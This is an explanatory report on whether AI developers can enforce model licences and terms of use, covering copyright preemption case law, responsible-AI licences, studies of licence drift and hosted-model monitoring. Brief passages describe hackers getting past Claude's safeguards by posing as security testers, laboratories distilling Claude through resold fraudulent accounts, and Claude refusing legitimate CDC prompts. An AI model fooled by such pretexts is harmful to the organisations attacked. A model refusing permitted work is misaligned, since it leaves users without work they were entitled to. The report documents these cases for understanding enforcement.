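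In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a licence that restricted how a buyer could use a product. ProCD had compiled telephone listings and sold them on discs, charging businesses more than consumers. The consumer licence allowed only non-commercial use, but Matthew Zeidenberg bought that version and sold access to the listings online. Judge Frank Easterbrook upheld the licence even though he assumed that copyright did not protect the listings. He reasoned that a copyright restricts everyone, whereas a contract restricts only the people who make it, so anyone who found a disc in the street could use the listings freely. He declined to rule that federal copyright law never preempts a contract.

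The Second Circuit in New York took the other view in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, and its terms barred commercial copying. It accused Google of showing its transcriptions in search results. Genius didn't own the lyrics, so it sued for breach of contract. Google said it had paid the lyrics' owners. The court held that copyright law displaced the claim, because a promise not to copy the lyrics gave Genius the same control over reproduction that copyright gives an owner. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023 (Property, intangible, *Copyright and the Right to Scrape Data*, 2024).

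Courts still disagree about whether the mere existence of a contract supplies the extra element (Skadden, 2024). The Fifth, Seventh, Eleventh and Federal Circuits have mostly followed *ProCD*, while the Second and Sixth have not. The Ninth Circuit matters most to AI companies because it covers California. Rub, a law professor who has studied these cases for years, says the court tends towards *ProCD*, though Henderson and Lemley are less sure.

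### Judge Alsup's three reasons

A contract can also fail because enforcing it would undermine the purposes of a federal statute, even if the contract creates nothing equivalent to copyright. This is conflict preemption. Courts had seldom applied it to contracts over copyrightable material until the Northern District of California's *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024), where Alsup dismissed X's claims in May of that year. He gave three reasons for holding that the Copyright Act displaced the claims about scraping and selling data:

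- X's users own their posts and give X only a non-exclusive licence, which carries no right to stop other people from copying. X was trying to obtain that right through its terms.
- Copyright law permits some copying without the owner's consent, as fair use. X's terms banned scraping whether or not it was fair use.
- Some of the data, such as user names and likes, isn't original enough for copyright. Congress left it free for everyone, and X's terms would have taken it back.

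Alsup limited the ruling in two ways. He distinguished standard terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people, which were his concern, from a contract negotiated between two sophisticated parties. He also accepted that a state may protect interests outside copyright, such as privacy, but X could not rely on privacy because it was willing to sell the same data itself.

In November 2024 the judge let X revive the claims about access to its machines. X now alleged that scrapers caused server failures and forced it to buy extra capacity costing over $100 million a year. The Northern District of California's later order in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024) kept the claims about copying and selling data out of the case. Authors Alliance's *Anticircumvention Law is Not the Right Solution to Webscraping* (2026) reports that the court eventually granted summary judgment (a ruling without a trial)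 against X on the remaining claims, because X could not show that scraping public data had caused actual damage.

Other judges don't have to follow Alsup, and a colleague in the same district has since ruled for a website in a dispute about AI training. Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' posts to train Claude. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims, but Judge Trina Thompson sent it back in March 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026), she found that Reddit's ban on commercial scraping imposed duties beyond those in copyright law. She decided only which court would hear the case, not whether Anthropic had broken any promise.

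Copyright law is more likely to displace claims that don't rest on a contract. According to Sookman (2025), a New York judge held in *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI* (December 2025) that copyright law displaced a publisher's claim that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself by training on the publisher's articles.

### Three clauses under both tests

How enforceable a restriction on AI is depends a good deal on what it restricts. Henderson and Lemley analyse bans on training competing models, terms that allow only non-commercial use, and "responsible use" terms such as a ban on disinformation. The table shows roughly what their analysis implies, assuming that the user validly agreed to the clause.

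| Clause | Court that follows *ProCD* | Court that follows *Genius* | Court that follows Alsup |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training of competing models | Probably enforceable | Probably preempted | Probably preempted |
| Non-commercial use only | Enforceable | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| No disinformation | Enforceable | Probably enforceable | Probably enforceable |

They consider the ban on training competing models the weakest because it resembles the restriction Genius tried to enforce. OpenAI probably owns no copyright in ChatGPT's answers, and it assigns the customer whatever rights it has, yet its terms restrict what the customer may make from them. Each of Alsup's reasons has a counterpart here. The ban gives the developer control over text it doesn't own, takes back rights it told customers they had, and removes a fair-use defence. Developers rely on that defence when writers sue them for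 training on books and articles, and the two authors find it hard to see why only developers should benefit from it.

OpenAI could reasonably reply that its ban restricts only one purpose, training, because customers may still copy an answer into a report, a website or a novel. Genius's terms prohibited copying itself. A judge in New York could accept this distinction, but might also say that training necessarily involves copying the answers and deriving something from them.

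A non-commercial clause has better support, since the court in *ProCD* enforced one. It also works somewhat like a price, because businesses that want to use the model must come back and pay. Even strict courts have tended to enforce promises to pay, which have no equivalent among a copyright owner's exclusive rights. Henderson and Lemley object that a developer who wants money could simply charge for commercial use, whereas a plain ban lets it exclude competitors however much they offer to pay. MiniMax's offer to authorise commercial use partly answers this objection, if it does grant permission to those who ask. Under Alsup's approach, wanting to be paid may hurt the developer's case, as it hurt X's.

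The ban on disinformation is the term most likely to survive preemption, because it has so little to do with copying. Henderson and Lemley imagine a group that pastes social media posts into ChatGPT and posts the replies to deceive voters. The group copies text that OpenAI doesn't own, which favours preemption, but OpenAI's complaint is about the deception. A judge could treat that as an extra element, and could compare the ban with the privacy protections that Alsup spared. Henderson and Lemley aren't certain that the ban would survive his test, and they warn against assuming that every term in a list of responsible uses is safe. Midjourney once threatened in its terms to "come find" users who infringed other people's intellectual property, and a contract claim under that term would be very close to a copyright claim.

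### One breach in two courts

Suppose a start-up opens an account with an AI developer and clicks "I agree" to terms that forbid training a competing model. The start-up buys two million answers to programming questions, uses them to train its own coding assistant, and sells that assistant. The developer sues for breach of contract.

A judge in Chicago would start with *ProCD*. Under that decision, the claim survives express preemption because the developer must prove an extra element, the start-up's promise. The start-up could then raise conflict preemption. Henderson and Lemley say the parties in *ProCD* had argued that defence, but the opinion doesn't discuss it, so the judge would have some freedom to consider it. If the judge rejected it, the case would move on to antitrust defences and proof of loss.

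A judge in New York would look at what the promise controls. The answers are text, which copyright covers as a type of material even if a machine wrote them and nobody owns them. The start-up promised not to copy and adapt them for a rival product. If the judge saw that as a promise about reproduction and derivative works, the developer would probably lose before anyone examined the start-up's records or profits.

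The developer would have a better chance in New York if its terms had allowed training for an extra fee and it sued for the unpaid fee. It could also have named a California court in its terms. Rub observes that choosing the forum can help against some defences, but not against conflict preemption, which is federal law everywhere.

### The case for enforcing the terms

Easterbrook's main argument is still persuasive. ProCD could offer consumers a low price only because it could stop businesses from buying the consumer version. If courts refused to enforce such terms, sellers might charge everyone more or stop selling to the public. An AI developer might raise its prices, restrict access or hide more of its models' output if customers could freely use that output to build rivals.

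The case for enforcing a negotiated agreement is stronger than the case for enforcing click-through terms. A bank that negotiates with a developer for months can refuse the ban on competing models, or accept it in return for a discount. Rub, who welcomed Alsup's ruling, thinks preemption would have been much harder to justify if X and Bright Data had negotiated their contract, because the state would then have been protecting the parties' freedom to set their own terms. Such a contract also has little effect on the public, while millions of identical contracts come close to creating a private law.

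Some precedents also favour developers. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), the Federal Circuit enforced a licence that banned reverse engineering, even though copyright law generally treats it as fair use. LinkedIn won after years of litigation against the scraping company hiQ by enforcing its user agreement. But Davis Polk's *Recent District Court decision casts doubt on terms of use barring data* warns that the reasoning in *Bright Data* could have significant consequences for companies that use their terms to keep data from AI developers.

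European law may be more favorable to developers on this point. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), a travel site had collected flight data from Ryanair's website in breach of its terms. The EU's highest court held that if neither copyright nor the database right protects a database, the EU's database directive doesn't limit the contractual restrictions its owner can impose. An owner with no property right may therefore be freer to restrict use by contract than an owner who has one, which is nearly the reverse of *Genius*. National contract and consumer law still apply.

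### Misuse and bans on competing

A developer that believes it owns a copyright might prefer to sue for infringement. It would then face the defence of copyright misuse, which stops owners from using a copyright to control things it doesn't cover. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), a software company's standard licence barred customers from creating competing software for 99 years. The Fourth Circuit refused to enforce the company's copyright because of that ban, even though the defendants had copied the program outright and had not signed the licence.

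In *Alcatel v. DGI Technologies* (1999), the Fifth Circuit applied the copyright misuse defence to a restriction involving hardware. The plaintiff licensed its telephone-switching software for use only with equipment it had made, and DGI copied the software to develop compatible circuit cards. The court held that the restriction was misuse because it gave the plaintiff control over products its copyright did not cover. Nvidia's rule that its driver may run only on its own chips could be challenged on the same ground.

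Misuse is a defence to infringement, so it doesn't directly defeat a claim for breach of contract. A developer that sues only in contract has to worry about antitrust law instead. Companies can generally choose their customers, and Henderson and Lemley note that a court rejected hiQ's argument that LinkedIn had an antitrust duty to give it access. But courts are more suspicious of a company that accepts customers only if they agree not to compete with it. In March 2024 a judge allowed customers to proceed with a suit alleging that LinkedIn gave better access to its data to companies that promised not to compete.

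Such a claim is still hard to win, because the customer usually has to show that the restriction harms competition in a whole market. That seems difficult while several companies sell models of similar ability. It would be easier if one developer pulled far ahead, or if all the leading developers imposed the same ban and left newcomers with nobody to learn from. A California statute also voids contracts that restrain people from a lawful business, but the state's supreme court held in 2020 that restraints between businesses are lawful if they are reasonable.

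### What a developer can recover

Damages for breach of contract are meant to put the developer where it would have been if the customer had kept the promise. In the start-up's case, the developer has received its normal price for two million answers. Its loss is the sales it would have made if the rival assistant didn't exist, but those customers might have gone to another competitor. If the start-up had used thousands of free accounts instead, the developer could at least claim the fees the start-up avoided. Alsup accepted lost fees of this kind as a plausible theory of damages when he let X amend its complaint, though X could not prove damage in the end.

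The loss must also have been foreseeable when the parties made the contract. In 2024 X lost a case against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had scraped posts for reports on hate speech. X sought damages for the revenue it lost when advertisers left after the reports came out. The court held that nobody could have foreseen this loss when the nonprofit accepted the terms in 2019. It also regarded this as a defamation claim presented as a breach of contract. X appealed, and Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that one of the judges questioned X's damages claim at the hearing.

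Courts would be most willing to enforce bans on harmful use, but a developer's losses from a breach of those bans are the hardest to measure in money. A developer whose model helps to spread disinformation suffers mainly in its reputation, and the deceived voters aren't parties to the contract. Bans on competing models are more likely to be preempted, but they protect income that a developer can at least try to measure.

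An injunction would often be more useful. US courts normally grant one only if the claimant would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair, and they also weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest. A court could fairly easily order the start-up to stop collecting answers. An order to delete its finished model would be more drastic, and the judge would want good evidence that the model derived its value from the breach. Some contracts state that any breach causes irreparable harm, but judges don't have to accept this. Meeker (2024), in *Data Scraping Opinion Implications for AI and Open Source Copyright Issues*, calls specific performance, an order to do what the contract requires, a rare remedy even in contract law, though the Software Freedom Conservancy is seeking it against Vizio.

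Parties can also agree in advance on the sum owed for a breach. US courts enforce such a sum if it was a reasonable estimate of a loss that would be hard to prove, but not if it is a penalty. X added such a clause in 2024, under which anyone who accesses more than a million posts in a day owes $15,000 per million. A developer could set a price for every thousand answers used to train a rival. English law is more permissive. Since a UK Supreme Court ruling in 2015, it has allowed a sum that protects a legitimate interest and isn't out of all proportion to it. A developer might therefore be able to justify a charge for military use even without a measurable loss.

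Finally, the developer can terminate the contract without proving any loss. A business that has built its products on a hosted model may fear this more than a lawsuit. Termination is a weaker threat when the user has downloaded the model, because the developer would need a court order to make an unwilling user delete the file.

### The first buyer of a chip

In *Lexmark*, the justices left open whether a seller can enforce a use restriction by contract against its own customer. A chip maker can still ask a data-centre company to sign a purchase agreement that bans military use and resale to weapons makers, and sue for breach. Copyright preemption shouldn't be an obstacle, because the promise concerns what a machine does, not copying a work. Antitrust law allows such limits on customers if they are reasonable overall.

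A label might be enough to make a contract. In a 2005 case about Lexmark's printer cartridges, the Ninth Circuit held that a customer could accept a single-use restriction by opening the box, because the box stated the restriction and the customer paid a lower price in return. A maker that prints "no military use" on a full-price chip and sells it through a shop has a weaker argument that the buyer agreed, particularly if the buyer sees the words only after paying.

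Damages would again be hard to prove, because the maker has been paid in full and has no obvious loss when its chip ends up in a drone. The maker would do better to set the amount of damages in the contract. It can also stop supplying a customer who breaks the agreement, which would deter a company that needs new chips every year but not a buyer who needed only one.

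## Reaching people who got the model from someone else

Under the doctrine of privity, a developer's contract with the first person to download a model does not bind anyone who gets the file from that person. Sellers have tried to get round this limit for more than a century, first with notices in books and contracts for bottled medicine. AI developers mostly rely on licences that require each recipient to impose the same restrictions on the next one.

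### Restrictions that travel with goods

The publisher Bobbs-Merrill printed a notice in its novel *The Castaway* that set the retail price at one dollar and warned dealers that it would treat a cheaper sale as copyright infringement. The department store Macy's knew about the notice and sold the book for 89 cents. In *Bobbs-Merrill v. Straus* (1908), the US Supreme Court ruled for the store's owners. Bobbs-Merrill had no contract with the store, and its exclusive right to sell copies did not let it control the price of later sales. Congress wrote this limit, called the first-sale rule, into the copyright statute the following year.

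The maker of Dr. Miles medicines did use contracts, which fixed the prices its wholesalers and retailers could charge. John D. Park & Sons, a wholesaler, refused to sign one and got the medicines cheaply by persuading dealers who had signed to break their agreements. Dr. Miles sued Park for interfering with its contracts. The Supreme Court held in 1911 that the agreements were unlawful restraints on trade, so Park was not liable for interfering with them. Since 2007, courts have judged agreements on resale prices case by case under US antitrust law, and a ban on military use would look much less suspicious than a fixed price. But a seller can still sue an outsider for interfering with a contract only if that contract is valid.

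Courts have been more willing to enforce restrictions against later owners of land. In *Tulk v. Moxhay* (1848), an English court stopped a man from building on the garden in London's Leicester Square because he knew when he bought it that an earlier owner had promised to keep it open. In "Equitable Servitudes on Chattels" (1928), the Harvard law professor Zechariah Chafee asked why goods should be treated so differently. He thought courts should consider whether a restriction served a useful purpose and how much trouble it would cause later buyers, rather than reject it merely because it was attached to an object.

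A recent case about a ship gave him some support. Dominion Coal had chartered the *Lord Strathcona* for several summer seasons, and the ship's owner then sold it to a company that knew about the charter. The new owner refused to honour it. In 1926 the Privy Council in London, hearing an appeal from Canada, ordered the new owner not to use the ship in ways that conflicted with the charter. It added that anyone enforcing such a restriction must have a continuing interest in the ship.

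English judges later doubted *Strathcona*. *Port Line v. Ben Line* (1958) concerned a ship that the British government had requisitioned during the Suez crisis. The government compensated the ship's new owner, Ben Line, and Port Line, which had chartered the ship from the previous owner, claimed the money. Mr Justice Diplock rejected the claim. He thought *Strathcona* was wrong, and said that it would not have helped Port Line anyway, because Ben Line had not known about Port Line's rights when it bought the ship. Some later English judges have accepted a narrow version of *Strathcona*, as a basis for ordering a buyer who knew about a contract not to interfere with it.

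American courts once disagreed about whether to enforce labels on gramophone records. The bandleaders Fred Waring and Paul Whiteman both had records marked as not licensed for radio broadcast. Pennsylvania's supreme court enforced Waring's label against a radio station in 1937. Three years later, Judge Learned Hand refused to enforce Whiteman's in New York, holding that the musicians' control over the performance had ended when the records were sold. *Lexmark* is much closer to Hand's approach.

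Molly Shaffer Van Houweling, a law professor at Berkeley, applied this history to software in "The New Servitudes" (2008). She argued that licences claiming to bind everyone who receives a copy work much like servitudes, so the old objections to servitudes should be reconsidered. One objection is the burden on later buyers of finding out about the restrictions. Software can display its terms on a screen, which makes them easier to discover, but somebody still has to read and interpret them, and standard licences help only if many people use them.

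This argument applies fairly well to model weights. A developer can easily put a licence in the same folder as the weights, but anyone can delete it just as easily. People also merge several models into one, and if each model forbade different uses, they would have the same trouble as people who build a large program from components with different moral restrictions.

A servitude would be poorly suited to model weights in any case. Dominion Coal's rights concerned a single ship that passed from one owner to the next. A person who downloads a model from a stranger makes a new copy, on their own disk, that the developer never owned or sold. A US court would probably have to make new law to attach the developer's restrictions to that copy.

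### Licences that tell users to pass them on

Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) let people use, change and share a model but forbid a list of harmful uses. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) argued for them on the grounds that companies had published many ethical guidelines that nobody could enforce, and legislation was slow. A licence would let the developer sue for breach of contract or for infringement of its intellectual property. Contractor and colleagues assumed that the developer held such property, which is doubtful for model weights. They warned that a developer who chooses this kind of licence must be prepared to enforce it, normally in court or by arbitration.

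The language model BLOOM, the programming model StarCoder and the early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion were all released under licences of this type. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) looked at 1.7 million models on Hugging Face. Almost 650,000 had a licence, and 12.1% of those licences restricted harmful uses. The 12.1% includes licences without RAIL in their name, such as Llama's.

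The flow-down clause is supposed to carry the restrictions beyond the first user. An older DeepSeek licence, reproduced by ScanCode LicenseDB, a reference collection of licence texts, contains a typical one. Anyone who distributes the model or a modified version of it must include the use restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in their own agreement with the recipient, and must tell later users that the restrictions apply. The clause also covers people who offer the model as an online service, so it is meant to reach customers who never receive the weights.

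Meta asks for less. Distributors of Llama 4 must pass on a copy of Meta's agreement, and they must prominently display "Built with Llama" (*The Llama 4 Herd*, 2026). The label makes it easier for later users to find out where a model came from.

A flow-down clause is only a promise by the person who distributes the model. If the distributor ignores it, the next person gets the file without any restrictions. If the distributor obeys it and writes the restrictions into their own agreement, the recipient makes the promise to the distributor, and the developer is not a party to that agreement. To enforce the restrictions, the developer would have to argue, as the Software Freedom Conservancy did in the Vizio case, that it was meant to benefit from the agreement. A developer could require distributors to name it in their agreements as someone who may enforce the terms.

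Even a well-informed distributor can leave users with confusing licence terms. DeepSeek made some smaller models by training other companies' models on the answers of its own large model. Chae and colleagues note that these smaller models come under both the permissive MIT licence and the original model's licence. A user who reads only the label "MIT" could miss Meta's restrictions on the versions built from Llama.

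### A model that changes hands twice

Suppose a developer in California releases a language model under a licence that forbids surveillance and requires anyone who shares the model to include the licence. A clicks "I agree", trains the model further to summarise chat messages, and uploads the new version to Hugging Face without the licence. B downloads it and builds an app that runs on B's own server. C, an employer, uses the app to search workers' private messages, a use the licence forbids.

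The developer has four possible claims against each of them.

| | Contract | Copyright, if it protects the weights | Servitude on goods | Interference with contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Liable for leaving out the licence | Probably liable | Adds nothing to the contract | Not liable, because the contract is A's own |
| B | Liable only if B knew the terms and accepted them | Probably liable, even if B knew nothing | Almost certainly not liable | Liable only if B got A to break the contract |
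| C | Not liable to the developer | Not liable for using an app on B's server | Almost certainly not liable | Not liable on these facts |

A is the easiest target, but A did not spy on anybody. A's breach was sharing the model without its licence, and the developer would have to show what loss that caused. A could plausibly answer that C would never have read the licence. A may also be anonymous and have no money.

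B's position depends heavily on what B knew. If A's page named the original model, a court might expect a software company to look up that model's licence. The developer could also send B the terms. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), the Second Circuit held Verio to terms it had seen many times while it kept collecting data from Register.com's computers. But Verio wanted new data every day, whereas B already has the file and needs nothing more from the developer. If the developer has no copyright to license, it is hard to see what it would be giving B in return for a promise.

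A copyright in the weights would make B liable, because B copied them when downloading and A had no right to give permission on the developer's behalf. B's innocence might at most reduce the damages. C would still not be liable, because C only sent messages to B's server and received summaries. If the app had installed the model on C's own computer, C would have made a copy as well.

An interference claim is designed to reach people outside a contract. In California, the developer must prove that the outsider knew about a valid contract and intentionally caused somebody to break it, and that the developer suffered a loss. B did not cause the breach, because A had already broken the contract before B was involved. The claim would be much stronger against a company that had paid A to send it a copy without the licence, but that company could still argue that copyright law displaces a claim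 that is really about copying.

If A had obeyed a RAIL-type clause, B would have promised A not to allow surveillance and would have had to put the same promise in the app's terms. C would then be in breach of a contract with B. B could close C's account, which is probably the most useful thing anyone in this example could do. But B earns money from C and might not want to look closely at what C is summarising.

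### How often the terms get lost

Judging by licence labels, A's behaviour is common. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub for software that used any of about 9,000 popular Hugging Face models. They analysed each program's structure to confirm that it loaded the model and did not just mention it in a comment. Then they compared the program's licence with the model's. They call the loss of restrictions between the two "licence drift".

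Of 362,424 links between a model and a program, 35.5% had conflicting licences under the study's rules. In 84.9% of these conflicts, the model had a licence written for AI, usually with use restrictions, and the program had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of the programs that used a model with an AI licence also had an AI licence.

These figures are better evidence that people who use the programs won't see the model's restrictions than that anyone has broken them. They don't show that a third of the programs broke a licence, because a programmer can put their own code under the MIT licence without claiming that the model is under it too. Many programs also fetch the model from Hugging Face when somebody runs them instead of including it, so the original licence stays where the developer put it. The result also depends on the rules for spotting a conflict. When Jewitt and colleagues applied the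 European Commission's licence-checking tool, which was not designed for AI licences, it found conflicts in only 3.2% of the links.

*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, traced chains from a dataset to a model to a program. Licences written for AI survived 4.2% of the steps from model to program, and 77.9% of those steps ended in a permissive licence. Of the 321 programs that used StarCoder and declared a licence, 314 did not include StarCoder's licence in their labels. The survival rate was higher than in the 2025 study, probably because this one covered only models that declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face. Both studies compared licence labels, not the full texts.

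*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), the team's other study, comes closer to measuring what people pass on, because it examined the files. It covered models under permissive licences, which require little more than including a copy of the licence and a copyright notice. Of these models, 95.8% did not include the licence text. Where a model did have the text and a notice, only 5.75% of the programs that used it kept the notice. Yet 74.2% of the programs had their own licence text and copyright notice in order, so programmers know how to meet these requirements for code but rarely do so for the models they use. They are even less likely to pass on a page of forbidden uses than a two-line notice.

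### Are the licences worth having?

Kate Downing, an American lawyer who works on open-source licensing, criticised RAIL licences on her website in 2023. She argued that licensing can't reconcile "open" with "responsible", because the restrictions are vague enough to worry honest users and hard to enforce against anybody else. The first Stable Diffusion licence, for example, forbids using the model to provide medical advice, and an illustrator drawing a leaflet for a clinic might reasonably wonder whether the leaflet counts. The licence also reserves a right to restrict forbidden uses remotely, but nobody can remotely restrict the use of a file on another person's computer.

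Supporters of the licences accept much of the criticism about enforcement. McDuff and colleagues, several of whom helped to create RAIL, write that tools for tracking whether users obey the terms are "severely lacking". Software that scans code can detect that a program uses a model, but not whether a hospital or a secret police force is running it. The researchers suggest "fingerprints" that identify a model, watermarks in its output and a public place to report breaches. The first two would help to establish which model somebody used, but the developer would still have to find out what it was used for, most likely from a whistleblower, a journalist or the user's own boasting.

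The best defence of the licences is that they can influence people even if nobody is caught breaking them. Contractor and colleagues said from the start that a licence also signals what its developer considers irresponsible and can help to establish norms. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) similarly finds that RAIL licences are useful for expressing ethical commitments but can't govern later harms on their own. The assessment it reports puts the requirement to "do no harm" in separate criteria instead of the licence. McDuff and colleagues report that a French government centre that advises on digital regulation has said it prefers models whose licences don't allow unethical uses. A company that sells to governments, or that has lawyers who read licences, has a reason to comply even if it will never be sued.

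Some evidence suggests that licence terms affect established organisations, though not always as the developer would wish. Huxiu's *中国开源大模型成全球AI底座，多国‘套壳’现象凸显* (2026), a Chinese business article, reports that national AI projects in Asia and the Middle East have built on Chinese models. It gives the models' permissive licences as one reason, and contrasts them with Meta's refusal to license some Llama 4 models in the European Union. An organisation that dislikes a restriction can often pick another model, which limits what any single developer can achieve by banning surveillance, since most of the popular open-weight models have no such ban.

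The norms may also be weakest for the most serious harms. McDuff and colleagues run an online tool that lets developers assemble their own RAIL licence from ten compulsory clauses and fifteen optional ones. By May 2025, people had used it to create 308 licences. They often chose to forbid disinformation, but less often chose the clauses on warfare and on injury or death. The researchers think developers saw those harms as unlikely for the kind of model they were releasing, not as unimportant.

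### What developers have done about breaches

The clearest public breach involved the Chinese military. Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), a Reuters report, describes a paper by six researchers, some of them from institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science. They further trained Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on military dialogues to make ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Researchers at a Chinese aviation company with military ties described using Llama 2 to train electronic warfare strategies, and another paper described using Llama 2 for "intelligence policing".

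Meta said that any use by the Chinese army was "unauthorised" and broke its policy. A spokesperson called one outdated model irrelevant beside China's own spending on AI, and a Meta executive doubted that 100,000 dialogues, a tiny amount of training data, could have achieved much. Dawn does not mention any legal action, and it is hard to see how any would have helped. Meta would have had to sue researchers of a foreign army, probably in China, over a file they already had, and it had lost no sales. A few days later, Meta announced that it would let US defence agencies and their contractors use Llama. It could do so because a licensor can always waive its own restrictions, which means the ban on military use lasts only as long as Meta wants it to.

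Sexual images made with Stable Diffusion have done far more direct harm. The model's first licence, from August 2022, forbade harming or exploiting minors and harassing other people, but users trained versions of the model to produce sexual images of real people and of children. Stability AI, the company behind the model, responded mainly by changing the product. It filtered explicit images out of the training data for version 2.0, released that November. People who wanted to make them could keep using the older version. Public authorities have taken the legal action. In May 2024, for instance, US prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of sexual images of children. They relied on criminal law, which applies whether or not he had accepted a licence.

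Disputes between companies have been about credit and money. In March 2026 the American company Cursor launched Composer 2, a programming model, without saying what it was built on. Users noticed a reference to Kimi, the model family of the Chinese company Moonshot, in a technical address. A post in the thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!* on Cursor's forum quoted the licence of Kimi K2.5, which requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. Cursor had announced annualized revenue of $1 billion the previous autumn, several times the revenue threshold.

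Cursor then confirmed it had started from Kimi K2.5, and said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the computing power used for the final one. But Moonshot did not complain. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that Moonshot said Cursor had used the model through a hosting company, Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. Such a private agreement can replace the terms of a public licence, so outsiders who see a missing notice can't be sure there was a breach.

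The evidence against the Japanese company Rakuten is also incomplete. Huxiu reports that when Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0 that same month, developers found a configuration file that listed the model's type as DeepSeek V3. Rakuten (2026) offers the model under the Apache 2.0 licence and credits "the best from the open-source community" without mentioning DeepSeek. That doesn't prove that Rakuten removed a licence notice. The legal question would also depend on which version of V3 it used, because DeepSeek released the first weights under its own licence, with use restrictions and a flow-down clause, and later versions under the MIT licence, which mainly requires users to keep the notice. Relabelling the first version as Apache 2.0 would have dropped the use restrictions, while relabelling a later one would at most have dropped the credit.

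In both cases, outsiders identified the original model within hours or days from traces the companies left in their files or addresses. Outsiders did so again in September, when the Saudi company HUMAIN presented its M3 model as "100% Saudi". Readers noticed that it was exactly the same size as MiniMax's M3, and a team member confirmed that it was based on the Chinese model. A developer can therefore hope to learn that a well-known company has built on its model. A forbidden use leaves no comparable trace, and the Chinese military work became known only because the researchers published papers about it.

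As of early December 2026, no developer of an open-weight model appears to have sued anyone over a use its licence forbids. Meta came closest in June 2025, when it sued in Hong Kong the company behind CrushAI, an app that makes fake nude images from ordinary photographs. That case was about the company's advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, not the Llama licence. A developer suing under a model licence would have difficulty proving a loss. It would also risk a ruling that the weights are not protected by copyright, which would weaken the licence against everyone else who has the model.

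## Control over hosted models

The provider of a hosted model can often enforce its terms without going to court. It can read each request, refuse it or close the account, and it doesn't need to own a copyright or prove a loss to do so. A customer who thinks the provider made a mistake has to appeal or sue. If the app that searched workers' private messages had sent them to the developer's hosted model instead of running a copy on B's server, the developer could have stopped the app the same day by closing B's account.

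### From sign-up to suspension

A provider can first apply its terms when a customer opens an account. It can check the customer's location, payment details and sometimes identity, and turn away anyone its terms exclude. Strict checks cost money and deter honest customers, so providers tend to ask little of ordinary users and more of people who want special access.

Providers also monitor traffic with classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise certain kinds of request. The ordinary commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic also trains the model to behave as its developers intend, which includes refusing some requests. These methods can obstruct legitimate work, since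 a question about a dangerous germ probably looks much the same whoever asks it. In 2025 the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem.

If a provider finds a breach, it can warn the customer, limit the account or close it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reported that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks of accounts since February 2024. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude against about thirty organisations, and it attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and investigated for ten days, closing accounts as it identified them.

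Such reports are good evidence that providers find and remove some serious offenders. They can't show what share of offenders providers catch, because nobody can count the ones they miss, and providers choose which cases to publish. Enforcement can also come too late, as it did for the few targets the hackers had already broken into.

A provider sees text but usually not what the customer does with it. A request to summarise 500 messages could come from an office manager or from an employer spying on union organisers. The hackers had told Claude that they were doing legitimate security tests. Many businesses also want providers to keep as little of their data as possible, which makes monitoring harder. Somebody who loses an account can try again under another name, buy access from a reseller or switch to an open-weight model.

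### Distillation through thousands of accounts

Distillation is hard to spot because each request can look innocent. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. A student might send the same prompt. Anthropic becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at one narrow skill.

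In that February 2026 post, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which wouldn't be unusual for a busy programmer.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it mainly sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to political questions that would pass censorship |
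| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, image understanding, and the use of tools and computers |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents |

Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. In Moonshot's case, the data matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

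Closing accounts had limited effect. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the laboratories got access through resellers, who replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

The company that published these figures has a commercial interest in the matter and used the same post to argue for export controls on chips. It has not published the underlying records. But three US security agencies later made a similar accusation. On 8 September 2026, they accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

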